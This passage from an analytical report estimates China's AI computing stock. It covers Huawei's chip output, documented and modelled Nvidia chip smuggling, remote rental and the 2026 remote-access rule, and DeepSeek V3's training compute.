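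Estimates of how many dies Huawei got from TSMC differ by almost a million. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that government officials had told him Huawei had more than 2 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes his calculation that this would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, along with his caution, "if true". SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates 2.9 million in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The CSIS figure, which came from unnamed officials, is a minimum, so both estimates could be right.

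The gap of 900,000 dies is enough for up to 450,000 910Cs, or about 350,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk's whole error range for legal purchases. But adding the dies to a count of finished chips would count most of them twice, because Huawei has already built them into chips that the count includes. The dies can be used to estimate how much of Huawei's past output depended on Taiwan, and how much longer Huawei could keep producing chips without SMIC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, projected in September 2025 that the stock would run out within nine months.

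Huawei also needed memory for these dies. Allen thought it probably had enough, because news of the American plan to restrict HBM leaked months before the rule appeared, giving Chinese buyers time to stock up. Patel and colleagues later estimated that Chinese companies had collected 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those between 2 December 2024, when Washington announced the restriction, and the end of the month, when it took full effect.

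Each 910B needs four memory stacks and each 910C needs eight, so the 2.9 million dies needed 11.6 million stacks. By SemiAnalysis' own numbers, then, Allen was right that Huawei had enough memory for the Taiwanese dies. SemiAnalysis regards memory as the bottleneck because SMIC was also making dies.

The number of stacks left is uncertain. Epoch AI starts from 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It estimates that production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, including those wasted in packaging failures. The remaining 2.8 million could supply 280,000 more 910Cs. The remainder depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share because it is a small difference between two large numbers. At 90% it would supply 410,000 chips, and at 70% only 150,000.

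According to Allen, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners had eased his worries about the supply of advanced chips. But an outside teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Ren may have been thinking of work still under way, though he was also speaking to the leader whose support Huawei needed most.

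### Three estimates of Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest estimate came from the American government. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, as saying at a hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also names Kessler, but The Wire China attributes the estimate to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

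Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 chips that September, made up of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, and said the figure of 200,000 was far too low. Nvidia told the US government in a report that Huawei would sell 1 million.

Kessler and SemiAnalysis were probably counting different things. SemiAnalysis counted every unit shipped, whoever made its parts. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China could make entirely by itself. A JP Morgan forecast reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* fits that reading. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2025. If Huawei paired all of them into 910Cs and lost a fifth in packaging, it would have about 250,000 chips, much closer to Kessler's number than to 805,000.

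Patel and colleagues are far more optimistic about SMIC itself, however. They thought it would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, four times JP Morgan's forecast and enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. The gap between the forecasts mattered little for the number of finished chips that year, because there wasn't enough memory for all the dies, but it will matter a great deal if China solves its memory problem.

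Each of the three had an interest in the answer. Kessler's bureau runs the export controls, so a low number makes its work look successful, and he was replying to members of Congress who feared that China was gaining ground. He also warned them against a false sense of security, which served his interest less well. He may have had secret intelligence, but he published no method, so outsiders can't check the figure.

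SemiAnalysis sells its research, so it benefits from a reputation for being right, and it shows its reasoning. It also campaigns for tighter controls on memory, and its forecast of a high number for 2025 and a collapse in 2026 suits that campaign.

Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell in China, argued in its report that if Washington kept it out of the Chinese market, Huawei's production and sales would "soar" and Huawei could satisfy global demand for AI chips. The Wire China found that the report contained no new modelling and relied on outside estimates, including those of CSIS, SemiAnalysis and Wall Street banks. The report also gave chip counts with no measure of how much weaker Huawei's chips are. Allen, whose think tank Nvidia cited, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, saw Huawei's Taiwanese dies as evidence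 against Nvidia's claim, asking why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many itself.

Nvidia's million is therefore weak evidence for a high figure, since much of whatever truth it contains comes from SemiAnalysis and the banks. More neutral sources have the same problem. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025, about 800,000, relies on SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis gives more detail than anyone else. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for Huawei. A reader of all four might think four analysts agree, when most of the agreement comes from SemiAnalysis.

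The bank Bernstein is a partial exception. It estimates 700,000 chips, split evenly between the 910B and the 910C. That is about 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis' 805,000, but about 30% less in H100-equivalents. The gap widens because SemiAnalysis counts a larger share of 910Cs, which have more than twice the peak speed of the 910B. For most purposes, 700,000 to 800,000 is the best estimate of the chips Huawei finished in 2025. Kessler's figure is a reasonable guess at how many it could have made without foreign parts.

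### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire calculated how much the exact number matters rather than trying to settle it. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, based on a statement by Huang, and multiplied each company's chips by their processing power. Huawei produced under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia if it made 400,000 910Cs, and about 5% if it made 800,000. Even when he assumed that Huawei's output would grow to 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its computing power fell to 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster.

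McGuire called 800,000 an aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate, but it almost exactly matched SemiAnalysis' estimate. He gives SemiAnalysis' 2025 figure as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which is close to what Patel and colleagues expected for 2026 if Huawei lost its foreign memory. His high scenario is therefore better treated as the ordinary one. His conclusion still holds, since even in the high scenario Huawei's output is a twentieth of Nvidia's.

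The comparison measures how far China could replace American chips, not how much computing power it has. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese companies rent foreign data centres that hold some of its chips. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, a much larger share than Huawei's 5% suggests.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share of this computing power would be just under 4%, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million chips.

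Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 if it had to rely on Chinese memory. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows why the total is higher. About 240,000 use Chinese HBM, close to the forecast. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use the old stockpile or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, a figure that Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

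The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, a version that Huawei seems to have designed around slower memory that China can make in quantity. SemiAnalysis had dismissed this option as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei found a use for it in the stage where a model reads a user's question, which needs less memory speed than writing the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* also gives a target of about 750,000, with full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year.

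ChinaTalk's Huawei figures match Epoch AI's totals for 2024 and 2025 combined, so they leave out everything made in 2026. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei alone will add almost as many H100-equivalents in 2026 as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese chipmakers. That would bring the Chinese-made stock to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. However, half of Huawei's new chips that year are 950PRs, which are much better at processing prompts than at generating answers.

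## Estimating smuggled and remotely rented chips

Company accounts and wafer counts are little help in estimating smuggled and rented chips, which make up about half of ChinaTalk's total. Smugglers falsify the records they leave, and a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia appears in the trade statistics as a Malaysian import.

### How smugglers hide chips

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through intermediaries, false papers or smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the usual method. The buyer sets up a shell company in East or Southeast Asia, which takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars. The shell company orders chips as if for itself and sends them on to China, sometimes labeled as tea or toys. Investigators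 may need years to expose the company.

In one case The Information uncovered, a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre, so that any visitors from Nvidia would find the chips at the location listed in the paperwork. The chips went to China some weeks later.

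A false destination can also be in the United States. The Wire China describes court documents about Hao Global, which bought 60 circuit boards from Lenovo in October 2024, each able to hold up to eight H100s, and told Lenovo's compliance staff that an American customer would use them. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, and a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

The largest American case involves alleged attempts to fool inspectors. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false papers that named it as the final user. Prosecutors allege that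 a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China, while the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial numbers and stick them on the replicas. No court has tested these allegations. Fortune (2026) reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the case does not name Supermicro itself.

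The alleged trick wasn't new. In 2025 testimony to Congress, Allen cited a report that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before inspections. Inspectors therefore can't rely on serial numbers and have to switch the servers on to learn whether the chips are there.

Prosecutors in Taiwan have accused nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports the allegation that 74 of them reached China, or about 590 chips at the usual eight per server. The suspects, who had links to Nvidia, Supermicro and three other companies, allegedly used shell companies and forged documents to export the servers, declaring Japan as the destination. The case is still before the courts. Taiwanese authorities came across the scheme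 while investigating drug smuggling, so other schemes of this size could easily have escaped notice.

Smugglers leave traces in records kept for other purposes. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story, describes an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to a Shanghai company in May 2025. The customs form called the goods "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. The price, about $264,000 each, was far too high for a chassis but normal for a server with H100s or H200s. Another Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan, and its lender filed the serial number with regulators. Bloomberg matched the number to a rack in the manufacturer's public warranty database. Loan filings are a good place to look for chips that a company would hide from American officials, because a borrower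 has little reason to hide its best equipment from a bank, but they cover only equipment that someone has borrowed against.

### Documented cases as a floor

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counts only chips that appear in records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS, 2026). According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the buyers often included the chips in large orders covering many products and suppliers. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. If the shipped chips cost about $30,000 each, the average price the universities and institutes paid, the two sets total about 500 chips.

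If the cases are real, a count like this gives a minimum. The true total may be much higher, and the count doesn't show by how much. C4ADS examined six months of government records for the university purchases and included only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

The minimum estimate is only as reliable as the cases it counts. Some shipments to Vietnam may have had an innocent purpose, since the country has chip-testing plants. C4ADS also reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* treats that whole sum as chips that moved on to China, but C4ADS gives it as the value of Megaspeed's imports. Adding it would make the documented total about 300 times larger. The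 total would also no longer be a minimum, because it would include chips not shown to have reached China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve alleged cases of diversion, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, but they put a figure on only one batch, worth $510 million. Counting only that batch from the Supermicro case and leaving out Megaspeed reduces the total to about 59,000. Epoch AI says its total is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, though it is almost certain that the true figure is higher.

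### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed's 111,000 H100-equivalents are the chips it imported that Nvidia didn't catalogue at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips, mostly powerful Blackwells, which could be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's range for the number that reached China therefore starts at zero.

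Later evidence hasn't settled the question. The Shanghai data centre where Bloomberg found Blackwell chips has ties to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent them there. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence, which would probably be refused, to send it American exports. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that the company would divert chips. That finding doesn't show how many chips were diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

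Nvidia's denials don't help much with the count either. When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that dealers had sold $1 billion worth of its chips in China in three months, Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. In March 2026, CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quoted Nvidia calling diversion "a losing proposition" because it doesn't service smuggled systems. Jensen Huang once argued that Blackwell racks, which can weigh over 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle, but the rack in the Shanghai loan filing was a Blackwell rack.

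Nvidia has commercial reasons not to look for smuggled chips, and the law gives it another. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Nvidia would probably have had no evidence of smuggling whether smugglers had moved 10,000 chips or 500,000, so its statement should hardly change an estimate. Its actions are more informative. Gulf News reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records.

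### Models of the smuggling nobody has seen

Researchers have to estimate undetected smuggling by extrapolating from known cases. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. They split smuggling into factors such as the number of sellers and how many chips each one sells in a year, gave each factor a range based on press reports, and had a computer draw thousands of combinations of values from those ranges.

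Epoch AI later reused the main ranges, which were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of the endpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips, close to the published median. The number of sellers has some support from news reports. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while The New York Times found almost 100 and spoke to 11. The figure for chips per seller has much weaker support. Some sellers mentioned dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order of 2,000. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and some may have been offering the same chips.

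Grunewald and Fist compared their result with online advertisements. They found 57 listings for servers containing restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave quantities, the server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and the individual chip listings about 400. Applying these averages to all the listings gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake and large deals rarely happen through public advertisements.

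In October 2023 the same two researchers thought there was an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median is eleven times higher. They had good reason for the change, because several newspapers had found large dealers in the meantime, but the change shows how much such models depend on what journalists happen to uncover.

ChinaTalk used a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. It expected more smuggling than in 2024 because the B200, a Blackwell chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, had become widely available, and the American ban on the H20 gave Chinese companies another reason to buy on the black market. It added 140,000 for 2024, for a total of 452,000. This total counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, but the mix of chips in Grunewald and Fist's 2024 estimate included many older A100s.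 Epoch AI calculates that their estimate comes to only about 103,000 H100-equivalents, though this correction is small compared with the range.

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It thinks these chips make up about a third of China's computing power, not counting chips rented abroad. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of the computing power inside China.

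Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method discounts the alleged cases for false reports and failed shipments, then divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. It gave a median of 530,000. The second method, which follows Grunewald and Fist, multiplies the number of sellers by the sales per seller. It gave a median of 700,000.

The detection rate matters most in the first calculation. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 80% of smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they detect 25%, it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's range for the rate is 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, and it acknowledges that it can't tell from the evidence which end is right. It based the median partly on an analogy with tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where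 they detect about 33%.

The rate could arguably be higher or lower. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, which makes chip smuggling easier to detect than drug smuggling. But Grunewald and Fist found that the US government had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* also suggests that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several methods.

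The agreement between Epoch AI's estimate and those of ChinaTalk and CNAS is weak evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started with the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's second method borrows from the CNAS model. All three estimates depend on the same few newspaper investigations, so if that reporting overstated or understated the size of the market, all three are wrong in the same direction.

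The lowest estimate came from American officials, who believed that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China by July 2025, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). They may have had secret intelligence, but they may also have counted only the chips they knew about, which would make their number another lower bound. Bloomberg had asked about the number because Chinese companies were planning data centres in western China that needed 115,000 restricted chips. Those plans show what the companies hoped to get, and some of Bloomberg's sources doubted that any network could smuggle so many.

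### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China, not counting the H20 and other models for the Chinese market. Converting gigawatts into a number of chips requires a guess about which chips they are.

An H200 uses up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, so 1.5 billion watts would supply about 2.14 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. The headline's "up to 1.5 million" is therefore the lower of the two figures. The B200s would still provide more computing power, because each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Together they would equal 3.75 million H100s, compared with 2.14 million for the H200s.

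Both totals are far above Epoch AI's. Even the lower one would mean that almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents had arrived in the first eleven months of 2026, three times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2025. Some of the gap may come from how SemiAnalysis converted chips into power, which it didn't explain. Data centres also need electricity for cooling and other server parts. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes all that, and each chip accounts for twice its rated power, the total falls to between 1.1 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The lower end would require about 400,000 to have arrived in 2026, close to the pace of the year before.

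SemiAnalysis tracks where Nvidia's chips go, so it may have better data than researchers who rely on newspapers. But it gave neither the number of chips nor the mix of models, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation. It also says the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion, which would be a large change from the official view in mid-2025. An analyst who uses the estimate should treat it as a range at least as wide as 1.1 to 3.75 million H100-equivalents and give it less weight than an estimate with a published method.

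| Source | Period | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | $15.1 million of chips, perhaps 500 | Individual purchases and shipments |
| US officials, in RCR Wireless News | To July 2025 | 25,000 chips | Unpublished |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips (17,500 to 780,000) | Simulation based on press reports |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents (176,000 to 565,000) | Similar simulation |
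| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged cases and a market model |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | To November 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1.1 to 3.75 million H100-equivalents | Unpublished tracking model |

### Chips that never enter China

Chinese companies can also use chips remotely, by sending work over a network to a data centre in another country. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips this way. The chips belong to a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. They are equivalent to roughly 5,800 H100s, but a count of chips inside China would include none of them. Indonesian import records would list the chips but not their users.

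From October 2023, American rules barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to a lawyers' commentary in The National Law Review (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that can't import chips.

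Rented chips are hard to add to owned ones. A company that rents a chip for six months gets half as much computing from it that year as from one it owns, so analysts should state whether they are counting chips at one moment or averaging them over a year. Access to rented chips is also less secure. SemiAnalysis argues that American authorities can watch what Chinese customers do in foreign data centres and cut them off if necessary. Rented chips may therefore add very little to what China could do in a confrontation with the United States, even if they add fully to what it can train today.

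Analysts can also count the same chip twice. Asia Times relays a New York Times investigation into Aivres, a Californian server maker that belongs to the Chinese group Inspur. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and the New York Times found that Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers. Aivres also supplied Megaspeed. If Chinese customers are using some of Megaspeed's missing chips in Southeast Asia, those chips count as rented. An analyst who takes the smuggled total from one source and the rented total from another could include them in both.

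### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A second article in The National Law Review (2026) describes the remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The same applies to companies from Macau and other places under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

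That threshold of about 750 H100s equals only 334 B200s. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta total about 83 million points, almost seven times the limit. Data centres that share computing or workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings.

Under the rule, a seller must collect information on how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, the seller must resolve the doubt before going ahead, or the government will presume that the seller knew about the Chinese users. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. An operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs authorisation, and one that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

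Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because Washington sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports on who receives the chips, where they go and how many are sent. Those reports should give the Commerce Department much better figures than outsiders have, at least for these five countries and for companies that report truthfully.

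The rule doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent in the United States, or computing used only for certain commercial recommendation systems. A Chinese company could also avoid the rule by renting 300 B200s from each of several unconnected providers, since each provider would stay below the threshold. The lawyers add that, in the bureau's current view, its 2023 rule already covered some rentals where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre. Operators who openly rented to Chinese customers may therefore have a legal reason to stop talking about it.

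Estimates of rented chips from before November 2026 may soon be out of date, and newer ones could be harder to make. A Chinese company that used to sign rental contracts in its own name now has a reason to rent through a shell company, as smugglers do when they buy chips. Some demand may also return to smuggling, which had less appeal while renting seemed legal. An analyst who lowers the estimate of rented chips for 2027 should therefore consider raising the estimate of smuggled chips.

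## Working back from a model to the chips behind it

Smugglers and their customers hide chips, but a working model is evidence that its developer had access to chips. A demand-side estimate is a calculation of how many chips a company or country must have, based on the models it trains and the users it serves. It includes smuggled and rented chips, even if nobody has found them. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in Thailand, The Korea Times reported. A demand-side estimate for Moonshot would include those chips, but it couldn't separate them from chips the company bought legally.

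### From a training run to a number of chips

The estimate starts with the amount of arithmetic in one training run. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the chips do about six calculations per parameter, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

DeepSeek published the figures for its V3 model in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run took about

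6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high. The next step turns calculations into chips:

chips = calculations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × length of the run).

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in practice they reach only a share of their peak speed, known as utilisation. Each of DeepSeek's H800 chips can do 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Training V3 would have taken about 920,000 chip-hours at full speed, and about 2.6 million at 35% utilisation. Roughly 2,000 chips could finish that in 54 days, or 1,000 chips in 108, so the chip-hour total alone doesn't show how many chips a developer used.

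The 35% comes from DeepSeek's own account, so it needs an outside comparison. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the hardware that several developers have disclosed, including the makers of Apertus, a public Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 million chip-hours on H200s, which have the same peak speed as DeepSeek's chips. That works out at 29% of peak, for a developer that faced no export controls. DeepSeek also did part of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so 35% is believable.

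### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The main run took 2,664,000, extending the length of text that V3 can handle took 119,000, and fine-tuning took 5,000. Dividing the total by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. The rental price is notional because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

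*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's design that training took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. But that estimate and the calculation above both rely on DeepSeek's statement of how much text it trained on. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights but not the training tokens, and training on twice as many tokens would have taken twice the computing.

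Nvidia's records probably don't independently confirm DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that internal Nvidia reporting gave the same figure, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. The passages he quoted match DeepSeek's technical report almost word for word, so Nvidia's staff probably copied the figure, though they had helped DeepSeek and may have known the real one.

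Some people doubted the claim because American models of similar quality had taken far more computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta that performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many. Most of that gap arises because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. OpenAI later reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that, like V3, uses mixture of experts. An analyst who had estimated V3's computing from its test scores, using Llama as a guide, would have overestimated it by a factor of 11 even if nobody had hidden anything.

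DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers less than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek wrote that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and CSIS's *DeepSeek* puts the number of those experiments in the hundreds. DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on answers from one of its own R1 reasoning models, and its table lists no chip-hours for building that model. So $5.6 million is a plausible price for the final run but a poor guide to what V3 cost to develop. DeepSeek also called the sum its "total training costs", which made it easy to misread.

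### How many chips DeepSeek has

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The total includes many H20s, so they warned against treating it as 50,000 H100s, as some commentators had. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading, serving customers and research. Patel and colleagues put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion.

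Patel and colleagues' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the detailed model behind these numbers, so outsiders can't easily check it. The team does mention that High-Flyer invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021 and that DeepSeek's job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of chips. The advertisements are weak evidence because they were meant to attract engineers.

In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (April 2025), the House Select Committee on China gave a figure of more than 60,000 chips, which "may have been" obtained by evading export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* shows that the committee took this number from SemiAnalysis rather than making a separate estimate, and the extra 10,000 are the old A100s.

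| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Legal to sell to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Not after October 2022 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

The 60,000 chips amount to fewer than 28,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Only the H100s point clearly to a breach of the controls, and they make up a sixth of the chips and about a third of the computing power. The committee didn't prove that DeepSeek had them or show how it would have got them.

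SemiAnalysis and DeepSeek could both be right, because DeepSeek never claimed that the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster were all it had. The 20,000 H800s and H100s could supply 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run used 1.6% of that. According to CyberScoop's account of the committee's findings, High-Flyer alone put at least $420 million into DeepSeek, or 75 times V3's reported training cost.

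The allegations about banned Blackwell chips concern a later model. V3 came out in December 2024, when Nvidia had only just begun shipping Blackwells in quantity, so these reports can't show that DeepSeek lied about V3. The Information's December 2025 report cited six unnamed people who described several thousand smuggled chips. In February 2026, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Will DePue made a similar claim in November 2026. If "several thousand" means 5,000, those chips are equivalent to about 12,500 H100s, nearly half of the total in the table.

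DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment on The Information's report. Nvidia called the alleged scheme far-fetched and said it had received no tips about "phantom data centers" but would pursue any it got, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. Neither response settles whether DeepSeek has the chips. The three accusations are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, since The Information's sources may include officials and DePue wrote after both reports had appeared. DeepSeek's use of Blackwells is plausible, particularly since investigators have found such chips elsewhere in China, but it is unproven, and the number of chips is even less certain.

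### How distillation breaks the link between quality and chips

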